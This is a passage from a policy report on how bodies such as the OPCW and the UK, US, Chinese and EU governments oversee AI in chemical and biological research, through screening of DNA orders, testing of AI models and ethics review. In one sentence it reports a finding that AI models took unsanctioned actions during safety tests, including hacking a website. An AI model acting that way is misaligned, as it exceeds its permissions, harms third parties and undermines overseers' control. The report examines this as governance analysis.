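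The technical details dated quickly. The participants said that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. About a year and a half later, King and colleagues posted their work on AI-designed bacteriophages. They had used genome language models, a different kind of tool, so the statement about protein design was not necessarily wrong. But a diplomat who read it in 2024 would have had little reason to expect an AI-designed virus so soon. The participants warned that some limitations might fade, and they expected their main themes to stay relevant for at least five years. Themes such as the step from digital design to physical organism have lasted much better than the technical details, which is a good argument for updating this kind of advice every year.

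The exercise avoided formal recommendations, but participants suggested next steps for an advisory body. They wanted it to keep a "continuous review" of trends in AI, possibly as a standing agenda item. The body would monitor these trends but would not approve individual projects. Participants also proposed a temporary working group on protein design and related risks, codes of conduct for responsible AI, and a primer explaining to governments what AI tools can and cannot do with biological data.

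On regulation, the participants only described the problem. They observed that too much regulation might harm biosecurity and that controls on access might limit international cooperation. They thought it was still unclear how best to oversee AI, and that any approach would struggle to keep up with new capabilities. Two days was too short to go further, and few of their suggestions would have helped a funder decide which AI projects to examine.

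### The working group on chemical weapons and AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger institutions than the BWC. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors, collects declarations from governments about their chemical facilities, and takes advice from a permanent Scientific Advisory Board. The board has followed AI for more than a decade, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the board's working group on AI.

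The OPCW's director-general announced the working group in July 2024. It worked throughout 2025 and published its report in March 2026. The director-general could create the group under the board's existing rules, but under the BWC draft any one government could block a similar group.

The group had 15 members from 14 countries. Most worked at universities, but others came from Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture, and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical synthesis. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture, who also sat on the advisory board, chaired the group. Speakers from IBM and Nvidia briefed it. This gave the OPCW expertise that the WHO's dual-use panel seems to have little of, judging by its members' job titles. But some members of the OPCW group worked for companies whose products it was assessing. The OPCW lists every member's employer, so readers can at least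 take this into account.

The group met three times in person, twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai, and held online meetings every two weeks from March to November. The European Union and the United States paid for its work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so governments that compete over AI were willing to support the same technical study. The members used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine their drafts, and human experts checked the text at every stage.

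The group's instructions covered six technical areas, including AI that plans chemical synthesis, automated laboratories, and the prediction of a molecule's properties. The director-general also asked what signs might reveal misuse of AI and which existing safeguards and governance frameworks could help prevent it. The group could therefore consider research review.

The group also had some experimental evidence. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) describes a study by Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology, who asked six AI tools how to make two precursors, or ingredients, of recently banned chemicals. The tools proposed 34 routes, and Steinöcker tried four in the laboratory. Some reactions produced the intended precursor, while others failed, in some cases because the AI's suggestion was wrong. Several of the proposed routes appeared to need only basic laboratory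 skills. The study was small and did not involve making a weapon, but it gave the group a direct test of how well AI-designed routes work in a laboratory, which the Trieste participants could discuss only in general terms.

In September 2025, the group's members who studied synthesis and automation agreed that making toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, even with automated equipment, which limited the immediate risk. In its final report, the group warned that AI could reduce the time and skill needed to design harmful chemicals. It cited the 2022 paper that Filippa Lentzos co-wrote, which showed that a drug-discovery model could be used to generate tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic.

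### Sixteen recommendations

Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools and staff, including an AI system to process governments' declarations, a secure chatbot, and virtual-reality training for inspectors. Two more cover training and partnerships for member countries, and another two call for monitoring, one of AI in general and one of automated laboratories. The remaining four concern outreach to AI developers and others, and three of these come closest to oversight of AI research.

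Under the first of the three, the OPCW would keep a list of companies that offer AI for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. It would warn the companies about the risks and "promote active governance approaches". The second calls for partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals, mainly to make developers more aware of the treaty. The third calls for a list of signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for, such as unusual query patterns. All three could be useful, but none gives anyone the power to refuse a project. The list of warning signs would mostly help after a tool was in use, when a reviewer could no longer change its design.

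Elsewhere in its report, the group described stronger measures that it called "possible" but did not include in its 16 recommendations. These were checks on users' identity and purpose, filters to block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and "red-flag" tests to find dangerous capabilities before a model's release. The tests come from a 2025 paper on biological AI models co-written by Doni Bloomfield, who also proposed the tiers of access to data. They would resemble research review if an outsider could stop the release of a model that failed, but in the group's version developers would carry out the assessments themselves.

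At the September 2025 meeting, the members who studied prediction and data had considered the need for a governance framework linked to the treaty. They discussed how existing AI governance could be extended under the treaty to limit high-risk applications, particularly generative models with dual-use potential. The final list of recommendations does not include such a framework. It also omits the idea, raised in the body of the report, that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards designed to prevent the misuse of AI in chemistry.

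The group did not explain these omissions, but its report suggests two likely reasons. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the group acknowledged, so recommending limits on AI models would have meant asking the organisation to exceed its powers. The group also adopted its recommendations by consensus, which tends to favour proposals that nobody opposes. A BWC committee would work under similar conditions.

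The BWC has no inspectors to equip with new software and no declarations on the OPCW's scale, so it would have nobody to carry out much of the advice in the OPCW report. A BWC committee would have to address more of its recommendations to governments, which have the power to require review of AI research. This would make its advice on such review more useful than the OPCW's, but also more contentious.

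### What happened to the advice

Germany, the European Union and India responded to the recommendations at a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026, and none of them asked for a rule on AI research. Germany welcomed all 16 and said it looked forward to concrete steps by the OPCW's staff (Korczynski, 2026). The European Union (2026) also welcomed the report and stressed that experts should monitor AI continuously. India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for member countries to hold consultations that would consider the cost and the effect on the OPCW's priorities. It also promoted a voluntary framework meant to make AI easier for countries to adopt.

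India's position resembles the concern of many developing countries under the BWC that security measures may limit access to technology. It suggests that agreeing on the science does not settle this dispute. Experts can establish that a tool might help someone make a weapon, but governments still have to decide how much peaceful use they are willing to restrict.

The advice given to the OPCW has had practical effects. Its Scientific Advisory Board recommended in 2018 that the organisation keep assessing AI and related fields, and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. In 2023 the board recommended close monitoring. The director-general convened ten outside experts in 2024 and then set up the working group. By March 2026 the organisation had also created a post for an AI adviser. The OPCW could take all these steps itself. The working group's first recommendation was again to continue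 monitoring, because it believed no single assessment would remain sufficient while AI was changing so fast.

That is a sound reason to keep studying AI, but it can also postpone a decision on oversight indefinitely, because there will always be a newer model to assess. An advisory body could avoid this by proposing an action for each finding. For instance, if tests showed that a biological AI model could design a working virus of a kind that infects people, the advisers could recommend that governments require outside review before similar models are released. The Trieste participants and the OPCW group described the risks to governments, but neither set a threshold for action.

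More recent activity on AI and chemical weapons has included training and technical cooperation. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that a four-day international workshop on AI and chemical safety opened in Hangzhou in September 2026. At the opening, Xie Yuansheng, a Chinese vice minister, offered to help develop shared AI tools that support the ban on chemical weapons and to help developing countries catch up in digital skills. Such help may make countries, especially those that worry about losing access, more willing to join later discussions of oversight. It would also give more governments people who understand AI well enough to review it.

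## What do national biosecurity strategies commit governments to do about AI?

The experts in Trieste and at the OPCW described the risks of AI and left decisions on oversight to governments. Many governments set out their plans for biological risks in a national strategy, which lists aims and intended actions and usually gives each one to a department. A strategy doesn't bind researchers or companies, and missing a target doesn't break the law, though ministers may face questions in parliament. The verb in each commitment therefore matters, because a government that plans to "require" something has promised much more than one that plans to "scope options".

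The United Kingdom has the fullest public record, with a 2023 strategy and two progress reports since. The United States has made fewer commitments on AI and biology and worded them more strongly, but it is harder to tell whether officials have carried them out.

### The British strategy of 2023

The *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which the Conservative government published in June 2023, covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It aims to make the country resilient to biological threats and a world leader in "responsible innovation" by 2030. Each of its 15 outcomes has a lead department. AI falls mainly under the fifth, on responsible innovation, which the government assigned to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

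Most of the strategy's references to AI are favourable. The government describes the AI and life-sciences industries as national strengths that could produce better vaccines, treatments and detection systems. A full-page case study praises AlphaFold, the protein-structure model from the London company DeepMind, and notes that DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biology, biosecurity, ethics and other fields before releasing it openly. The consultation was a careful step, but DeepMind chose the experts and made the decision to release the model itself, so it was not research review.

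In a short passage on risk, the UK government warns that the convergence of bioscience with robotics, machine learning and AI has led to automated biology, "creating new cyberbiosecurity risk". Cyberbiosecurity concerns attacks on the computers, data and networked equipment that laboratories depend on. One paragraph earlier, the government warns that someone could misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens, but it does not suggest that AI might help to design them. The WHO had made the same omission in its framework nine months earlier.

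The commitments on research are more promising, though none is specific to AI. The government says it will "continue to work closely" with public research funders so that security concerns remain part of funding decisions, and with journals and preprint servers to reduce information hazards. It also plans to promote codes of conduct for researchers that align with the WHO's framework. These commitments support research review, and funders could apply them to AI as written. But the government is mostly promising to continue existing work, and the commitments don't specify how many projects funders examine or what they look for.

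The language on DNA synthesis is weaker still. The government promises to agree a "proportionate approach" with industry and universities, which "could include incentivising" the screening of orders and customers, as well as requirements for anyone selling or operating benchtop machines that make DNA. The summary of planned actions also lists a programme to minimise the risks from biological data "without stifling innovation", which could eventually affect the data developers use to train biological AI models.

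### What the government did next

In October 2024, Pat McFadden, a senior minister in the new Labour government, told Parliament that it had adopted the previous government's strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The first action relevant to AI came the same month with DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA, and companies make them to order for laboratories. Suppliers screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence matches something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The guidance sets baseline expectations for suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines, but it is voluntary.

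The second action was to test AI models. The government had set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced ones. The first progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), lists among the government's achievements a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. The government also reports that it has worked with companies to address risks and "develop their own thresholds", meaning the level of dangerous ability at which a company would take extra precautions.

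This kind of testing resembles research review in that outsiders assess a risk, but they have different powers to act on the result. The institute can warn a company, publish its findings and advise ministers, but the strategy gives it no power to refuse a release, and the companies set their own thresholds. The institute also does not decide how much danger the government will accept. In a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence share responsibility for chemical and biological risks, including defining thresholds for harm. DSIT, which then contained the institute, was responsible for promoting responsible AI and its uptake. The departments would therefore need to coordinate a good deal before anyone acted on a worrying result.

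DSIT also created a panel of outside experts, the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, which had met six times by July 2025. The panel helped DSIT choose its priorities, including DNA screening, data security and the convergence of engineering biology with AI. It also recommended the screening guidance. Like the BWC's proposed advisers, the panel's members advise on policy and do not examine individual projects.

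By July 2026 the UK government's tone had changed. Its second progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), says that new capabilities are developing faster than traditional policy can adapt, "creating gaps in oversight, biological security regulation, and preparedness". It notes that AI and other advances give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost, and could help hostile groups pursue biological weapons. It also warns that someone could corrupt the data used to train biological models. But the report also celebrates an AI-designed vaccine from the University of Cambridge and describes public health officials using AI to predict which bird flu strains might infect people.

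The British strategy's most significant new commitment is to "scope options to legislate" once Parliament has time for a bill. New laws would implement the strategy's recommendations and aim, among other things, to reduce the dual-use risks of using AI in biology in a proportionate way. This is the closest the strategy has come to binding rules on AI and biology, but its wording only commits officials to list possibilities. These might include reviewing biological AI models before release, or they might equally be limited to DNA screening and tighter control of data.

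The record on screening is a reason for caution. In 2025 the government planned to implement its guidance over the next year, "including putting it on a statutory footing if deemed necessary and appropriate". It then surveyed companies and laboratories to find out how many were following it. In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of screening and presented it to DSIT and the advisory panel the following month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). In July 2026 the government promised to "determine if" the guidance should become law, with the decision still a year away.

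A week after the report came out, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT, the department in charge, with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Ministers still seem interested. In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quoted people familiar with the plans as saying that one option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and tell the authorities about suspicious orders.

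The largest sum has gone to defence against biological threats. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new non-profit organisation. It will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing power and free use of their models. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office does not give it a role in reviewing research, though it will employ the mix of AI specialists and biologists that a reviewer of biological AI models would need. If ministers asked it to judge general-purpose models, it would be reviewing OpenAI and Anthropic while they provided up to two-thirds of its initial support.

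### Does any of this review research?

The UK government's 2023 promise to keep considering security in funding decisions depends on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The government counts UKRI's updated rules among the achievements of 2026. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last revised on 2 June 2026, applies to everything UKRI funds, in Britain or abroad.

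UKRI lists examples of research that someone might misuse, and several involve AI. One is using AI in research relevant to pathogens or toxins, such as the "computational design or redesign of pathogenicity-related genotypes", meaning the genetic features that make an organism cause disease. Another is AI that designs experiments without human intervention. UKRI also lists sharing data on dangerous sequences, and "unrestricted access" to predictive and computational technologies that may enable risky research. The last example could cover openly releasing a biological AI model.

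Applicants for UKRI funding must identify any risk of misuse and weigh it against the benefits. The experts who assess the application must consider whether the work is justified and whether a safer method would do, and must raise any concerns. UKRI considers those concerns before it awards the money. It may seek more advice, require a formal risk assessment, attach conditions, or make the grant depend on review by a local safety committee. Grant holders must report significant new risks during the project. UKRI says that it will fund risky work only with appropriate safeguards and oversight, so this is research review by a funder that can refuse the grant.

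UKRI's statement covers more AI research than the 2026 American policy, which leaves out most purely computational work, but it gives reviewers little help. It doesn't list the model capabilities that should cause concern or require a reviewer who understands machine learning. A reviewer who is an expert on influenza might not notice that the riskiest part of a proposal is the plan to put a model online. Researchers are also only "encouraged" to seek independent oversight before they start.

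If UKRI had funded the bacteriophage project, making a virus that attacks harmless bacteria would probably have raised few questions, because the statement's examples of harmful agents are mainly pathogens of humans, animals and plants. The open release of Evo 2 is closer to what the statement covers. A reviewer could have asked what the model was able to design, and the developers could have given a good answer by citing their limits on its training data. A company spending its own money would not have had to answer such questions.

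### American strategies

The Biden administration published its National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The strategy organised federal work around risk awareness, prevention, preparedness, response and recovery, and its prevention plans included stronger biosafety and biosecurity in laboratories. It focused mainly on pandemics, accidents and weapons programmes, and did not commit the government to reviewing the development of AI models.

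The Trump administration dealt with AI and biology directly in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). Most of the plan is about winning what it calls a race for global dominance in AI, but it ends with a page headed "Invest in Biosecurity". Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* quotes the main commitment, to "require" all institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers with robust screening of sequences and customers. The government would also create ways to enforce this, help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with security agencies on testing AI models for national security risks.

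"Require" is much firmer than any wording in the British strategy. The requirement covers what scientists buy, though, not the research they propose. A university that used an approved supplier would comply, whatever its scientists had asked an AI model to design. Suppliers could also still sell unscreened DNA to customers without federal funding, unless Congress passed a law.

Progress has been difficult to see. An executive order of May 2025 had already given the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the existing federal framework on screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes technical work that federal standards experts are doing with industry, but as of July 2026 the Service had been unable to determine whether a replacement framework existed. ASPR, a federal health agency, promises on its web page *Synthetic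 Nucleic Acid Screening* to provide an update "once the revised framework is available". Strong wording in a strategy is of little use to laboratories if they cannot find out which rules apply.

American plans for testing models are also mostly voluntary. The Star reports that a June 2026 order called on technology companies to give the government access to their models but did not require them to seek approval. American strategy has been less stable than Britain's. President Biden issued an order asking nearly every federal agency to help prevent threats from AI, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in 2025. American rules on dual-use research come from funding policy, and the AI plan does not change them.

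### Strategies elsewhere

Other governments often treat AI as something to build or use. India's BioE3 policy, approved by the cabinet in August 2024, is a strategy for the biotechnology industry. Its main AI commitment is to set up "bio-AI hubs" under the Department of Biotechnology, where researchers can combine biological data with machine learning. The hubs will support developers of biological AI models. They would be a natural place to introduce some review of misuse, but the government created them to speed up research.

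Australia's National Biosecurity Strategy, which its federal, state and territory governments released in August 2022, has almost nothing to do with dual-use research. It is chiefly about keeping out pests, weeds and diseases that threaten farms and wildlife, which is what "biosecurity" usually means in Australia. Technology, research and data make up one of its six priorities, mainly because they help inspectors find and track invading species.

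China's cybersecurity standards body published its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding text that covers AI in general, in September 2024. The framework warns that AI could make it easier for people without expert knowledge to design and make biological and other weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training data. Evo's developers took a similar precaution with viruses. However, the framework leaves the choice of data to developers, and separate rules govern ethics review of research in China.

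The table compares these documents. The last column covers only AI research, so a promise to screen DNA orders doesn't count as a promise to review research.

| Document and date | Treatment of AI | Main action promised | Responsible body | Degree of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, strategy, June 2023 | An opportunity, and a source of cyberbiosecurity risk | "Continue to work closely" with funders; possible incentives for DNA screening | DSIT | Names AI |
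| UK government, progress report, July 2025 | May help people misuse chemistry and biology | Keep testing advanced models; develop "proportionate policy solutions" | DSIT and its AI Security Institute | Monitoring |
| UK government, progress report, July 2026 | Is outpacing oversight | "Scope options to legislate"; "determine if" DNA screening should become law | DSIT, until its merger that month | Monitoring; review possible but not promised |
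| US National Biodefense Strategy, October 2022 | No commitment on AI research | Strengthen laboratory biosafety and biosecurity | Several federal agencies | None |
| *America’s AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | Could help malicious people make pathogens | "Require" federally funded institutions to use screened DNA; test models | White House science office; CAISI | Monitoring |
| India, BioE3 policy, August 2024 | A tool for the biotechnology industry | Set up bio-AI hubs | Department of Biotechnology | Names AI |
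| Australia, National Biosecurity Strategy, August 2022 | No commitment on AI research | Use technology and data against pests and diseases | Federal, state and territory governments | None |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Could make weapons easier to design | Advise developers to exclude sensitive training data | National cybersecurity standards committee | Names AI |

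None of these governments promises in its strategy to require review of AI research. The British and American governments, which say the most about the danger, both chose to test models and screen DNA orders.

### Why governments prefer testing and screening

DNA screening is attractive because it happens when a computer design is about to become a physical thing. Someone who has used AI to design a virus still needs its genetic material, and most laboratories order that from a supplier. The supplier can screen the order without knowing how the customer arrived at the sequence or judging whether the science is worthwhile. The 2024 American framework, as quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, calls screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology.

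Synthesis screening is also politically easy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum in the United States to bipartisan support, a series of biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants the requirements written into law. Few scientists have asked for more review of their own grant applications, but suppliers have a commercial reason to want mandatory screening. Many already pay to screen orders, and a competitor who skips the checks can undercut them. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a mandatory rule would put suppliers on equal terms and reduce costs through economies of scale.

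The case for testing is that it can show what a finished model is able to do, which reviewers struggle to predict from a plan. Tests also reveal behaviour that nobody would have put in a proposal. The Star reports that in August 2026 the AI Security Institute published findings that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website. Because only a few companies build the most advanced general-purpose models, one expert team can examine most of them. Reviewing every university project that uses machine learning on biological data would take far more people.

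Both measures also suit governments that want to encourage the industry. The British strategy repeatedly promises to be proportionate and to avoid stifling innovation. A scientist whose DNA order passes an automatic check loses hardly any time, while a committee review may take months.

The main objection to screening is that AI can design working sequences unlike anything on a supplier's list of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* judges that list-based screening "will likely fail to detect AI-generated agents over time" and recommends a standard system that uses AI itself. Better software would help, but it would have to keep up with design models. It also could not stop a buyer from looking for a careless supplier in another country or acquiring a benchtop DNA synthesiser. The Star notes that British rules will have limited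 effect unless other major centres of DNA synthesis coordinate with them. Hopkins is more hopeful and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

State institutes have concentrated on testing the leading companies' models, but a university laboratory may build the model that is best at designing viruses. CSIS wants CAISI to test biological design tools as well, including non-commercial ones, which would be sensible. However, testers usually receive a model after its developers have chosen the data, spent the money and begun planning the release. A government without the power to delay that release has to rely on the developers' willingness to act on its concerns.

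The more basic objection is that neither measure involves asking whether research should go ahead. In the bacteriophage project, a supplier checking the DNA orders would have found sequences related to a harmless laboratory virus and rightly filled the orders. Testing a leading chatbot would have revealed nothing about Evo. The important questions were which viruses to leave out of Evo's training data and whether to release the model openly, and both came up long before anyone ordered DNA.

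Supporters of screening rightly reply that research review depends on honest applicants. Someone who wants a weapon will not fill in UKRI's form, but may well try to order DNA. Screening therefore protects better against malicious buyers, while review is better at stopping well-meaning scientists from releasing something dangerous. If a government could fund only one, screening would probably be the right choice, because it also covers pathogens made without AI. The British and American governments can fund both, and UKRI's statement shows that adding AI to an existing review need not cost much.

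British ministers are also considering whether, and how far, to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large collections of genome data, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by The Star. If ministers did intervene, and someone had the power to refuse a partnership, the government would be reviewing plans to build a biological AI model before training began. The idea does not appear in the July 2026 list of commitments.

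## Has any government brought AI research under review?

Some governments have moved beyond strategies to binding rules for researchers or developers. China has gone furthest. It requires organisations, including companies and universities, to submit ethically sensitive AI research projects to a committee that can refuse them. But the rules do not require the committee to consider whether someone could use a project to make a biological weapon. In 2024, the United States encouraged institutions to review biological AI models, but it dropped this advice in 2026. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risks, but its AI law exempts research.

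### The American guidance of 2024

The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern had two categories. Category 1 covered research involving listed agents and outcomes, and Category 2 covered research likely to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, such as one that scientists had made more transmissible. Projects in both categories needed review before they could receive federal money, and an official of at least assistant secretary rank, or that official's deputy, normally had to decide on Category 2 projects.

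The policy addressed AI under a separate heading, for research outside its scope. There the United States Government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever paid for it, if it could produce dual-use models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel biological agent or toxin. The institution would assess the benefits and risks "to determine if the research should be conducted" and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

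A university that followed this advice would have been carrying out research review, because its committee could have stopped a project. The advice covered in silico research and the building of biological AI models, and it was more specific about models than the WHO's framework or the draft report under the BWC. The word "directly" probably excluded general-purpose models, and perhaps models that only predict protein shapes, but it would have been hard to argue that it excluded a model that writes whole virus genomes.

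The advice was voluntary, though. The government gave institutions a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, according to ASPR's web page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, President Trump issued an executive order under which agencies would revise or replace the policy. A university considering a review process for AI models had little reason to base one on a policy that the government had just said it would change.

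### The 2026 replacement

The executive order set deadlines of a few months for new restrictions. In September 2025 the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The White House science office approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. The administration released it on 28 July, according to *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an announcement by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

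The 2026 policy replaced the entire 2024 policy, including its advice on AI models, and contains no similar advice. As a result, the United States no longer encourages review of in silico research and biological AI models, and a group of agencies only monitors them.

The policy's text does not quite draw the clear line between high-risk research and purely technological studies that Nextgov said it was trying to draw. The United States Government tells institutions that receive federal life-sciences money to check all their life-sciences research against its definitions, and it counts genomics and bioinformatics as life sciences. Read literally, this means that a university laboratory training a genome model has to do the check. The check would be short, because dangerous gain-of-function research must involve a biological agent, and a computer model is not a microorganism or part of one.

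The policy does stop federal funding for some purely computational work, but the restriction depends on where the research is done and who does it, not on what a model can do. Agencies may not fund life-sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. A project to build a harmless protein model with such a partner would lose its federal money. An American laboratory, however, could use a federal grant without any special review to build a model that designs viruses. The rule may help keep expertise from hostile governments, but it does not help anyone decide which models are dangerous.

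The practical effect of losing the 2024 advice is hard to judge. Few institutions probably had time to act on it, and institutions can still review AI models if they want to. But biosafety officers could cite the advice as an official text when asking computer scientists to come before a committee. The advice also established that the decision to build a model was a proper subject for review, whereas the 2026 policy treats that decision as something for officials to watch.

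### What American rules require in December 2026

The new policy is in force, with staggered deadlines for carrying it out. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers from the day of the release, describes the agency as still working with the administration on implementation.

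Until the guidance and the review system are both in place, the 2025 order continues to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. The suspension halts funding for making a risky virus from an AI design, and no reviewer can approve the work, but scientists can still build the AI model.

A scientist who makes a false declaration about laboratory work loses federal funds and may also be sued, because anyone who takes the money must confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception. Each year, institutions must also report potentially dangerous work that they pay for from other sources. Developers of AI models do not have to make a comparable declaration about what their models can do.

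Companies that fund their own research have even fewer duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The programme requires a company to get permission to keep a listed virus, but not to train a model on the virus's genome.

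The newest American rule, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, covers DNA orders. The White House released it on 5 November 2026 to replace the old screening framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. The suppliers must verify the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, "not necessarily on the developers" of biological design tools or the AI models behind them.

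Congress could go further, and senators have introduced bills on standards for biological data used in AI, on the misuse of AI to develop biological and other threats, and on the next official assessment of biological dangers. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these bills would appoint anyone to review plans for a biological AI model. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

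### China's ethics committees

China approached the subject through research ethics. In 2023 its Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology commission, issued trial measures for science and technology ethics review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*), which took effect on 1 December that year. The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as research that involves neither but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

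Organisations that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and include experts in the relevant science, ethics and law. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and two-thirds of the members present must support each decision. Once work has begun, the committee reviews it at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Anyone who starts without the required approval may face official penalties, and criminal charges if they have committed a crime.

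A second set of measures deals only with AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* dates their adoption to 20 March 2026, and the government published them on 3 April. Their article on ethics committees refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only for sensitive research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, nevertheless reports that all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI must have one. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an outside service centre.

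The procedure resembles the review of a medical study. Before starting, the project's leader submits a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, expected uses and ethical risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it. The review happens early enough to influence how developers train a model.

Some projects need a second review by experts whom a ministry or provincial government appoints. The 2023 list of these projects has seven kinds of research. Four are biological or medical, including inserting human stem cells into animal embryos and creating new species with a major effect on human health, values or the environment. The other three are about AI: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making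 systems used where there are risks to safety or health. The 2026 measures repeat these three with small changes. The experts review the first committee's opinion, and that committee then makes the final decision based on their advice.

### Is biological misuse a ground for refusal in China?

Neither set of measures mentions biological weapons, dual-use research or deliberate misuse. The 2026 measures give committees six subjects to consider: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. They do not require a committee to consider weapons, but it could reasonably raise biological misuse under human well-being, which includes whether a project's risks are in proportion to its benefits. It could also cite the danger to life and health that brings a project within the measures.

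A reviewer of a biological AI model would want to know whether the training data include viruses that infect people. Under the Chinese measures, reviewers assess whether the criteria for selecting training data are reasonable, but as part of fairness, alongside bias and discrimination.

Officials have been more concerned with other harms. When the industry ministry started a pilot programme for the reviews in May 2026, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks behind it. CSET, an American research centre, translated an earlier draft of the ethics measures as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* and summarised their purpose as ensuring that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China's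 Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. This may be one reason the ethics measures leave out weapons, but the law was written for biotechnology, and a team that only trains models may not think of it.

A model that designs proteins or genomes would not normally fall under any of the three AI categories for second-level review, though an automated laboratory in which AI chooses and runs its own experiments might count as a highly autonomous system with safety risks. A team that used AI to create a dangerous new organism would need expert approval under the category of new species. The measures refer to research on "synthesis", so it is unclear whether this category also covers a team that only designs the organism on a computer.

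The system also relies heavily on the people it is meant to check. The project's leader first judges whether the work poses an ethical risk, and the committee usually belongs to the organisation that hopes to benefit from the work. Having outside members on the committee helps, and American universities use internal committees too. But a company's committee may find it difficult to refuse a model that the company's future depends on.

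### The European Union's rules on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act addresses biological risk by regulating the AI market. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks they could create across the EU, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists making biological weapons easier to develop as one of those risks.

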